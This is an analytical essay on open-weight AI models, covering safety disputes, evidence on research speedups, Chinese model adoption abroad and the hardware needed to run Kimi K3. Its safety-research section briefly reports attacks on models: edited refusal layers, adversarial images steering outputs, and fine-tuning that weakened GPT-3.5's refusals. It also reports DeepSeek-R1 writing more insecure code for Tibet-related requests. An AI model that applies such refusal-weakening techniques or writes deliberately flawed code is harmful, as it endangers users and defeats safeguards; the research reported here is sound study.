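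People who worry about AI safety have long disagreed about open release. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of a few people gaining control over the most powerful AI and its values. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but agrees that restrictions may favour large companies.

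Amodei responds by proposing to test closed models too and to exempt less capable models. The exemption would protect most small developers, but not one that tried to publish a model as good as Anthropic's, and that is the kind of competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear.

Open weights spread power less widely than their supporters sometimes suggest. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. Bostrom notes that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours already rich governments and companies. Some people would prefer that to one laboratory gaining enormous power through a lucky discovery.

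Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to make AI systems more varied, because people can customise them. Tse and colleagues worry that many applications built on the same few models will share the same faults. Both could be right, since a bank and a hospital might turn one open model into two very different assistants that an attacker could fool with the same trick.

### Whether one country can hold back alone

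If American companies stopped publishing weights, people everywhere could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Releasing an American model that was no more capable than Kimi would add little risk, and withholding it would mainly mean fewer users for American models. Mishcon de Reya also expects sophisticated attackers to obtain advanced capabilities whatever the restrictions.

This is a good argument for releasing a model that is no better than existing open ones. It does not apply to the first open model to reach a new level of capability, because there is nothing equivalent to download. The developer of that model decides for every country whether the capability becomes openly available. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and conclude that developers need common standards.

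Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. Meanwhile, he expects limits on chips to slow the training of models that American law doesn't cover.

Chinese companies have shown some willingness to be careful. Z.ai helped write the guide that recommends stricter triggers for open models, and Moonshot gave up some of K3.1 Pro's cybersecurity ability. But both acted voluntarily, and another company could decide differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that American and British government bodies have called restricting the release of frontier weights one of the strongest safeguards available, but no government has a clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

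## How much open release speeds up research

The ATOM Project expects that a government restricting frontier weights would give up a lot of research, and even Bostrom thinks that sharing probably speeds up progress, but neither measured the effect. Since 2025, researchers have come closer to measuring it by counting papers and tracking what happened after particular releases.

### What researchers do with weights

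In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) asked what people can do with a model's weights that they cannot do through a closed service. They searched for papers that named any of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, in the title or abstract. For each family, they read up to 100 of the most cited papers. Of roughly 550 papers, 258 had used a model in a way that required its weights. All 258 appeared between 2019 and 2024.

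| Kind of work | Share of the 258 papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Ohio State researchers trained open models on chemistry, and one then beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks |
| Examining internals | 27% | Researchers traced how certain layers contribute to a prediction |
| Compression | 27% | Nvidia cut a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion |
| Other modifications | 16% | Meta's researchers changed how Llama 2 tracks word order so that it could handle longer texts |
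| Continued pretraining | 8% | Researchers trained GPT-2 on a large amount of Spanish |
| Combining models | 8% | A Cairo University team joined an X-ray model to a language model to draft radiology reports |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Researchers ran compressed models on two phones |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

For comparison, the team read about 200 papers on closed models, mainly GPT-4 and Claude 3. Nearly all the researchers who used these models only prompted them and studied the answers. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's closed models through the company's paid service. That service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, half the limit when the CSET project began, and showed users very little of what happened during training.

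University researchers wrote or co-wrote 87% of the 258 papers, and company researchers 50%. About 65% had an author at an American organisation and 38% had one at a Chinese organisation. Miller and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these shares, because academics publish more than companies do and the sample favours American models and papers in English.

The report makes a good case that weights allow more kinds of research, but a count of papers cannot show how much faster research goes. The team discarded papers that did not need weights, so the 258 it kept can't be used to work out what share of AI research depends on weights. A published paper also doesn't show what its authors would have done without the model. Some might have trained a smaller one or picked another question.

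One of the most influential papers in the sample illustrates the problem. In 2022, university researchers published FlashAttention, an algorithm that lets a model handle long texts faster and with less memory. At least seven other papers in the sample use it. Miller and colleagues count the paper as a modification of GPT-2, but the researchers trained their own copies of GPT-2 to measure the gain in speed, so they needed OpenAI's published design more than its weights.

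### How widely scientists use open models

Two larger studies used software to read papers and covered far more of science. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 522,248 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 AI models. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. When scientists adopted an open model, they trained it further in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models.

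However, most of these models were small, and the largest group worked with images, not text. Even in 2024, nearly three-quarters of the adopted models had fewer than a billion parameters. In every field the typical model was at least three years older than the paper that used it, and in physics it was six years older. So a model with a trillion parameters may take a long time to help physics research, if it ever does. Use of closed models was also growing much faster, by 423% a year from 2020 to 2023 compared with 24% for open ones, though from a far lower starting point.

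Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, looked only at language models and found 157,446 papers whose authors had used one between January 2023 and June 2026. Papers that relied on a single model family are the most informative, because their authors had to choose one. The share of these papers using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while the share using open-weight models rose to 44%. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight share.

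Dunivin doubts that scientists are choosing open models out of a commitment to open science. Llama and Mistral both lost share between 2025 and 2026. Among papers that used a single model family, he estimates, after adjusting for field and date, that 37% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9% of those with no visible link to China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, which probably explains part of the difference. Many of these researchers may have wanted any good, cheap model they could access, open or closed.

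### What followed DeepSeek-R1

R1 offers a better test of speed, because outsiders had spent four months trying to figure out how a similar closed model worked. OpenAI had introduced o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had taught the model to reason, and had hidden most of the reasoning from users. Many groups guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps or had a second model grade each step. DeepSeek's paper of January 2025 showed that simply rewarding correct answers could teach a model to reason.

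Four days later Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that his group had reproduced the basic effect for less than $30 of computing. Their small model learned to check and correct its own attempts at a puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. This was a toy version of R1, but it showed that a student could afford to experiment with the method.

Larger reproductions appeared by March. DeepSeek had also tried the method on a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) starts from the same model and reports better scores than DeepSeek's in mathematics and science after a tenth as many training steps, using a simple, older training algorithm. Steps vary in size, so this does not mean a tenth of the computation. The developers released their code, data, settings and weights, more than DeepSeek had released.

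*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and two partners, applied the method to ten base models. The team found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which most other groups had used, could follow instructions and reflect on their own answers before this training. This finding supports the doubts about research that relies on Qwen. The researchers could check this only because several companies had released base models.

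Other groups copied a different part of DeepSeek's work, the training of smaller models. DeepSeek had used R1 to write about 600,000 worked solutions, added 200,000 other examples, and trained the smaller models on the whole set. It published these models but not the examples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how outsiders made substitutes for the examples, mostly by giving R1 new problems and keeping the solutions that passed a check. The table compares 32-billion-parameter models, about a twentieth of R1's size, on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest.

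| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000, unpublished | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Within about three months, outsiders could match DeepSeek's small models with data that anyone could download. They could also do it with little computing power. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, s1, on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes, using 16 chips.

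Some claims from this period were overstated. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) repeats the claim that the model OpenThinker-32B beat R1 on the MATH500 test with 14% of the training data. But Zhang and colleagues report that several of the public datasets, including the one used to train OpenThinker, contained some of the test's questions.

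The reproductions also did not show how to make another R1, which is the hardest part. A group that trains a small model on R1's solutions still depends on R1. Without DeepSeek's training data, nobody outside the company can say how much of R1's behaviour came from the rewards and how much from the examples it was trained on beforehand. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) faces this problem in explaining why R1's reasoning sometimes resembles a person's. R1 may have developed these habits from the rewards, or learned them from examples that DeepSeek had selected and corrected.

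R1 was only partly responsible for the change. Moonshot published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, at almost the same time, with a paper on a similar method, and Ai2 had described training with checkable rewards in November 2024. Without R1, other researchers would probably have reached the same point within months. Still, DeepSeek's release persuaded thousands of people to stop guessing at the method and gave them a strong model to copy from.

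### What changed after AlphaFold2

Biology has the most rigorous comparison of research before and after a release. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years and cost $100,000. In July 2021, Google DeepMind gave scientists hundreds of thousands of shapes predicted by its model AlphaFold2.

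Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the fact that some proteins already had a known shape. For those, the predictions added little. For the others, which made up 92% of the 570,000 proteins in their main dataset, the predictions were new information. The economists therefore compared how research on each group changed:

effect = (change for proteins without a known shape) − (change for proteins with one)

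Comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affected research on both equally, such as the pandemic or a change in funding. They found that basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. They found no increase in early drug research on these proteins, and biologists kept working out shapes in the laboratory at about the same rate.

The result is impressive, but it is limited evidence that open weights speed up research. The effect is relative, so some of it could come from biologists moving from familiar proteins to new ones, without doing more research overall. Most biologists also needed only the predicted shapes, so DeepMind could have achieved much of the same effect by publishing the predictions and keeping the model closed.

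Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more favorable figure from the Innovation Growth Lab, which found that researchers using AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more new laboratory-determined structures. DeepMind supported the study, but the lab kept control of it. The study measured an association, and Hill and Stein mention research showing that highly productive biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2. Those biologists might have submitted more structures even without it.

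There is less evidence on language models. Researchers in the field became more active on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, after Meta released the first Llama in February 2023. But ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, and growing general interest in language models could also explain the increase.

### Safety research

Some safety research requires access to a model's internals. In one paper that Miller and colleagues reviewed, a team in Singapore identified the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for refusing harmful requests, then edited them so that trick prompts worked less often. Other researchers used a model's internal numbers to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Developers need to know about such attacks, though publishing them also helps attackers.

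Researchers have also made important safety findings without access to a model's weights. One group fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service and found that a few harmful examples weakened its refusals, as did about 50,000 harmless ones. The group also tested Llama 2, an open-weight model, but could have made the main finding with OpenAI's service alone.

*Position* (2025), a proposal that closed laboratories should have to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used Llama or models derived from it. It adds that developers of closed frontier models later adopted several of the results. If small models can support this much work, safety researchers may lose less than people expect when a developer keeps its largest model private. They would still need access to the larger model to check that a defence that works at 7 billion parameters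 also works at a trillion.

### Whether weights are enough for science

James Landay, who heads Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, thinks people arguing over open weights are overlooking what science needs. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (August 2026), he says that people who download weights still cannot see what the model learned from or why it behaves as it does. He calls this "open distribution", not an open model. He wants developers to release the code, the tools, and either the training data or an account of it that outsiders can audit.

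He gives examples of research that can't be done with weights alone. Researchers need to know what text a model was trained on to study how that text shaped the model's cultural assumptions, or to check how fairly it represents different groups of people. He also thinks outsiders need more than weights to test new designs at the scale where new abilities appear.

Access to training data helps researchers study "glitch tokens". Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training. If one of those tokens hardly ever occurs in the training text, the model learns almost nothing about it and may produce nonsense when a user types it. Someone with only the weights can look for tokens whose numbers seem barely trained and guess at the cause. With OLMo, they can check that guess by counting how often each token occurs in the training text.

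Ai2 benefited from this as well. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with developers from 14 open projects, an Ai2 developer recalls a paper on glitch tokens by two outside researchers. That paper led Ai2 to study how vocabulary affects the stability of a training run, which the developer says "made our models better". This is a single anecdote, and nobody has published a full count of what researchers have done with OLMo. The CSET study doesn't provide one, because Miller and colleagues chose popular, high-scoring model families, none of which was released with its training data.

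Landay is persuasive on questions about the data itself, but less so on the history. He points out that the Transformer, attention and mixture-of-experts models all came from published research. Other laboratories built on them mainly by reading papers, so these examples support publishing methods more than publishing datasets. Testing a new design at full scale also takes thousands of chips, which no release of data will provide. Landay argues that universities should build leading models themselves, but few could pay for it.

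A researcher may need both kinds of release. Researchers can use K3's weights to study how a very capable model works internally. OLMo is a weaker model, but it lets them trace a behaviour back to the training text that caused it.

### Who learns from whom

Closed laboratories can read everything that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ai2 publish and use what works without saying so. Open release therefore probably speeds up closed research too, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. This makes comparisons between open and closed laboratories a less reliable way to judge open release, because the closed ones have benefited from the same papers.

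Developers of open models may in turn owe some of their progress to closed ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges and train their own models on them. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based this on account and network records that outsiders cannot inspect. Elon Musk and other critics replied that Anthropic had itself taken other people's work. In 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

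The argument resumed after Moonshot released K3. In an article for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, Elly Rostoum writes that the American government accused Moonshot of building a "sophisticated internal platform" on American intellectual property. She thinks Americans would be fooling themselves if they blamed distillation for their country's lost lead, because the success of two Chinese laboratories is good evidence that their researchers are talented. The July industry letter defended distillation, while Anthropic wants to stop it when it is done on an industrial scale.

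Companies usually object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service, not of copyright, according to the software analyst firm RedMonk (2026). This is a weaker legal position than the word "theft" suggests. Distillation is acceptable when the developer allows it, as DeepSeek did with R1. Most of the groups that copied R1's small models were distilling.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model gained from them. The smallest of Anthropic's figures, 150,000, is more than the 114,000 examples used to train OpenThinker, so it could have been enough to teach a model a particular skill. But DeepSeek would not have learned from Claude's answers how to design latent attention, nor would Moonshot have learned how to keep a training run stable. Distillation might explain part of an open model's test score, but it cannot explain the techniques that other laboratories borrowed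 from the papers.

### A comparison that would settle the question

No study so far has tested whether researchers given a model's weights finish sooner than similar researchers given only a closed service. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) outlines a similar experiment, in which comparable groups would all adapt the same model but only some would receive the developer's scripts and testing tools. Any difference in cost would then have to come from the scripts and tools.

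OLMo would suit a wider version of that experiment, because Ai2 can decide what to withhold. Ai2 could randomly assign teams to use an unreleased version through a chat service, with the weights, or with the weights, data, code and checkpoints. Every team would have the same computing budget and the same list of open research questions. The organisers would record how long each team took to reach an answer that an independent group could confirm, and would count the failures. If teams with the weights took a median of four months and those with the chat service took six, the weights would have made the work one and a half times as fast. Comparing the teams that had only the weights with those that had everything would test Landay's argument.

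Such a trial would miss the gains that build up when one laboratory improves another's technique and a third adopts the result. To measure those gains, a developer would have to give a new model to half of the interested laboratories, chosen by lottery, a year before the rest. The early recipients would need to keep the weights and their findings private for that year, which could be difficult, since the first Llama leaked within about a week.

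## Whether adoption abroad gives a country influence

Nobody can assign models to countries by lottery, as Ai2 could assign versions of OLMo to research teams, so it is harder to test whether adoption brings influence. People who argue about this also tend to conflate the two. Several groups have tried to count how many people abroad use a country's open models, but those models could be very popular without helping the country's government get something it wants, such as a contract, a vote on a technical standard or silence about Taiwan.

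### Counting the users

Chinese open language models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 leading models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

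Downloads don't directly measure how much a model is used, though. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so a testing program that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the total. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about 33 million downloads, roughly as many as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Moonshot. Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with a target for its size. By that measure, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short.

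Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove the automatic downloads. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also counted only models less than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. They included models for images and other purposes. In the year to August 2025, China's share of downloads was 17.1% and America's was 15.8%. More than half of the downloads were of models from individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage or adapt companies' models.

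Traffic reflects actual use more closely than downloads do, but the public figures mostly come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Longpre and colleagues distrust these figures because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and models, and because people are more likely to use it for models they can't easily get elsewhere. The figures also leave out the use of models that companies run themselves.

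The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a report on American use of Chinese models on 20 November. According to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, the report found that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, "most of them Chinese". eWeek's headline, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, attributes the whole 60% to Chinese models, which is a larger claim.

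| What it measures | Period | Chinese share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Copies made inside a company |
| Downloads of new models of all kinds (Longpre and colleagues) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | Chinese models that someone else repackaged |
| New models adapted from leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | Adaptations that companies keep private |
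| Tokens from the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% | Closed models, less popular open ones and self-hosting |

The number of tokens is also a poor measure of spending. The House report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren. Suppose that 60% of tokens cost $1 per million and the other 40% cost $30 per million. The cheaper models would account for 60 ÷ (60 + 1,200), or about 5%, of spending. If the expensive models cost only ten times as much, the cheaper ones would account for about 13%.

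The lead in open models has also changed hands quickly. Mistral's early models put Europe ahead after ChatGPT came out, Meta's Llama 3 then put the United States ahead, and Qwen and DeepSeek later overtook Llama. Europe's share of newly adapted models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% two years later. Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37% to nothing in a year. If use alone produced influence, France should have had considerable influence in early 2024, but it is hard to say what that influence was. This history fits Brookings' view that people adopt the best model they can get, wherever it comes from.

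### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees looked closely at three American companies. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that one of them, Airbnb, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises around 250,000 customer support cases and calls. Airbnb's chief executive has called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026).

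DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. One of these models is part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. DoorDash could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, trained its model Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an outside programmer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

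The companies find Chinese models useful, but it is less clear what the Chinese government has gained from their use. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The committees worry that nobody can easily trace who is using these models. That is a problem for American officials, but it would also be one for Beijing, which can't threaten to cut off users it doesn't know about.

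Anysphere has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere was under investigation at the time, and its new owner, SpaceX, makes the competing Grok models, so other companies may have less reason to switch. Still, Anysphere evidently thought it could stop using Chinese models, even though it had built its main model on one.

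All three companies employ good engineers and operate in a country with many alternatives. Switching might be much harder for a ministry with two programmers, but the committees did not study one.

### The same model used in three ways

How much power a Chinese developer or the Chinese government has over a user depends mostly on where the model runs. For example, three insurance companies could use the same Chinese open-weight model to answer customers. The first could download the weights and run them on its own servers, the second could use the model through an American cloud company, and the third could send its customers' questions to the developer's service in China.

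| | On the insurer's own servers | Through an American cloud | Through the developer's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access? | No supplier, for the version it already has | The cloud company, or the US government through it | The developer, or the Chinese government through it |
| Who can see the questions? | The insurer | The insurer and potentially the cloud company | The insurer and the developer |
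| Who earns money? | Suppliers of chips and electricity | The cloud company, and the developer if the licence requires it | The developer |
| Who controls later versions? | The developer makes them, and the insurer decides whether to install them | The developer makes them, and the cloud company decides which to offer | The developer, which can also retire the old one |
| Who shapes the answers? | The developer through training, and the insurer through fine-tuning | The developer, the cloud company through filters, and the insurer if the cloud allows fine-tuning | Mainly the developer, which can change the model or its filters at any time |

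The Chinese government has the least power over the insurer with its own servers. The American government could still ban that insurer from using the model.

The weights are only numbers, so they cannot send the insurer's data to China by themselves, but the software around them could. Some older formats for storing weights can contain hidden programs, and an agent with access to email or files could take a harmful action. DoorDash told the committees that it accepts only secure file formats, checks that files have not changed, and treats the model's "inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted". These precautions make sense for a model from any country.

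The risk to data is much greater when a company uses the developer's own service than when it runs its own copy of the model. The House Select Committee on China has claimed that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems linked to a Chinese military company, as HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* reports. That claim concerns DeepSeek's own service, so it doesn't apply to Airbnb's copy of Qwen in the United States.

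The developer also earns more from its own service, and a free download can lead people to that service. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3. Moonshot may also earn money under K3's licence when an American cloud company sells access to the model. The House committees see such licences as a sign that Chinese companies have started to charge for the dependence they created. But according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, it is uncertain whether Chinese developers' ways of making money from open models will last.

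Download counts therefore mostly measure the kind of use that gives Beijing the least power. The number of foreigners it could cut off or watch depends on how many use services in China, which Hugging Face cannot measure.

### The next version

A permanent download protects a user only from losing that version of a model. Sharma argues that countries become dependent on "the next release they don't have". A country that cannot make its own models must go back to a supplier for each improvement. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that in July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI, including open weights. The November House report repeats that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

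How strong would such a threat be? A user who might lose future versions can either keep the old model or switch to another supplier, and will choose whichever costs less. The most the user would give up to avoid the cutoff is therefore

the smaller of (cost of keeping the old model) and (cost of switching)

Suppose a bank would lose $2 million over the next two years by staying with an ageing model, but could replace it for $300,000. The bank would then give up at most $300,000 to avoid the threat. DoorDash's answers suggest that switching is cheap for most uses and expensive for a few. The cost of switching should also include any higher price or worse performance afterwards, so a heavy user might find switching very expensive if the only good alternative were a closed model at 30 times the price per token.

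Beijing's leverage therefore depends a lot on whether other countries publish good models. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report found that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report. If Ergo performs as well in practice as it did in Amazon's tests, a cutoff is already less of a threat.

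The Chinese government would also have to stop several companies at once, since a user who lost access to new Kimi models could switch to Qwen or GLM. The threat might work only once, because a Chinese cutoff would probably lead governments to look for models elsewhere, as Ng thinks the American cutoff of Claude Fable 5 did. Beijing might gain more influence by giving friendly governments new models a few months early, which would reward them without driving everyone else away.

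### Political answers and insecure code

A developer's training affects a model's answers wherever the model runs. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre downloaded the weights and ran the models itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not explain the result. The US government wants people to choose American models, but others can repeat the test with the same weights.

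Two months later, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The rate was 27%, compared with 19% for ordinary requests. The researchers did not claim that DeepSeek had intended this. They suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

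The House report cites similar research, but Uren finds its discussion of security "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, and Uren replies that this is presumably true of any AI system. Extra flaws in code endanger whoever uses it, but they would give Beijing power only if Chinese hackers knew where the flawed code was running and could reach it. No public evidence shows that these hackers have used flaws this way.

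Biased answers may have even less effect in most companies. Airbnb's guests, for example, are unlikely to ask its customer service assistant about Tiananmen Square. The bias matters more in a general assistant, a school's homework helper or a tool that journalists use to summarise the news. Adopters can also reduce the bias. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further on about 40,000 prompts so that the model would answer questions on subjects that China censors. But adopters may not notice a slant that shows up in what the model leaves out.

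No published study has tested whether people who use a Chinese model for months come to agree more with the Chinese government. The tests described here measured only what the models wrote.

### Chips and cloud services

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, describes sales of Chinese cloud services as one of the long-term aims of free Chinese models. Those sales could give Beijing more power than the models do, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. Sharma gives examples of models and hardware arriving together. Huawei launched an Arabic language model when it opened a group of data centres in Egypt. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business, which now spends about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure.

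In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day under pressure from the United States. Malaysia's interest in a Chinese model almost led to a hardware sale, but the United States visibly changed Malaysia's policy without supplying the model.

Chinese developers are also adapting their models to Chinese chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said suited the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its spring 2026 model running on the day it came out. If new Chinese models always worked best on Chinese chips, people who liked the models would have a reason to buy the chips. That has not happened yet, since engineers need only days to get a Chinese model running on American hardware.

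Airbnb's Qwen models run in American data centres, and many African countries' national AI projects rely heavily on American clouds. In Egypt, Huawei might have sold the data centres without the Arabic model, as it has sold network equipment for decades without any AI model. None of these examples clearly shows a customer choosing an open model first and then buying Chinese hardware it would not otherwise have bought, which would be needed to show that the model caused the sale.

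### Ethiopia's phone network

Much of the American fear of Chinese models comes from experience with Chinese telecom equipment. The chairmen of the two House committees recall that an intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Small American phone companies kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Sharma notes that the removal is still unfinished after six years.

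She thinks Ethiopia is a more useful example. In 2006 ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national phone network. Western lenders would not match the offer, and China did not ask Ethiopia to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition and would be repaying the money for over a decade. It had lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

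Sharma sees the same pattern in AI, except that Ethiopia bought expensive equipment with cheap credit, while countries today get a free model and pay for the chips, cloud services and training that go with it. Many of the same companies are involved, and governments again choose the Chinese offer partly because it seems to leave them in control.

The comparison fits data centres fairly well but weights badly. Ethiopia could not copy a ZTE base station or choose freely who repaired it. A government can copy a weight file for free, owes nobody for the file, and can run it on a competitor's chips. Ethiopia's second supplier was also Chinese, while a government unhappy with Qwen can choose a model from the United States or France. Sharma accepts much of this and calls the current dependence "shallow".

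The chairmen argue that models may be harder to remove than radios, because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. This does make models harder to find, but once a company has found one, removing it requires no physical work on towers. DoorDash estimated that removal would take six months in its most difficult case.

It is also unclear how much political power China gained from telecom. Huawei holds a leading position in the patents that 5G networks need, which gives it strong influence over technical standards. Open models don't obviously lead to the same position. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that many leading Chinese models have come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives patent rights away. Sharma shows that Ethiopia's government lost bargaining power over its own phone contracts, but gives no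 example of the country changing its foreign policy to please Beijing.

### How to recognise influence

The House committees have some evidence of what Beijing intends. They cite the State Council's call for internationally influential open-source projects, and researchers at a state academy who wrote about binding foreign users to Chinese technology. But these intentions are poor evidence that foreign users have become dependent on that technology. Qian makes a similar complaint in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that Americans often mistake China's ambitions in AI for achievements.

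Better evidence would be a government decision that changed because of the models. A government might drop a complaint against China because it feared losing the next Qwen model, or support a Chinese technical standard because its ministries already used compatible software. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that 29 countries became founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and links open weights to the spread of Chinese standards. To test whether the models made a difference, a researcher could compare how members and similar non-members vote on standards, and check whether the heaviest users of Chinese models were already more likely to side with China before they adopted them.

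Hill and Stein's method for studying AlphaFold2 would also work for testing whether countries that adopt Chinese models buy more Chinese hardware. Suppose Chinese suppliers' share of AI hardware purchases rose from 20% to 35% in countries that built national systems on Chinese models, and from 20% to 30% in similar countries that chose American ones. The choice of model might then explain the extra five percentage points. An experiment could test whether the models affect political opinions by giving volunteers either an unmodified Chinese assistant or another one for several months and asking both groups the same political questions before and after.

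Cursor may soon provide a test of lock-in. If Anysphere replaces Kimi within a few months and its customers hardly notice, then even a company that builds its main product on a Chinese model can switch away easily. If Anysphere tries and has to return to Kimi, the committees will have much stronger evidence of lock-in than they had in November.

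## What individuals can do with near-frontier weights

Critics of open release worry less about companies like Anysphere, which had engineers, customers and money when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, than about what one person could do with similar weights. But an ordinary computer has far too little memory to run the largest models.

### Who can run Kimi K3

The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is roughly

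number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights need about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The published download is 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the 4-bit figure, probably because Moonshot stores some parts at higher precision. Running the model also requires memory for the key-value cache. The table shows how many Nvidia chips are needed just to hold the weights.

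| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed at 8 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 80 GB | 35 | 18 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 20 | 10 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 10 | 5 |

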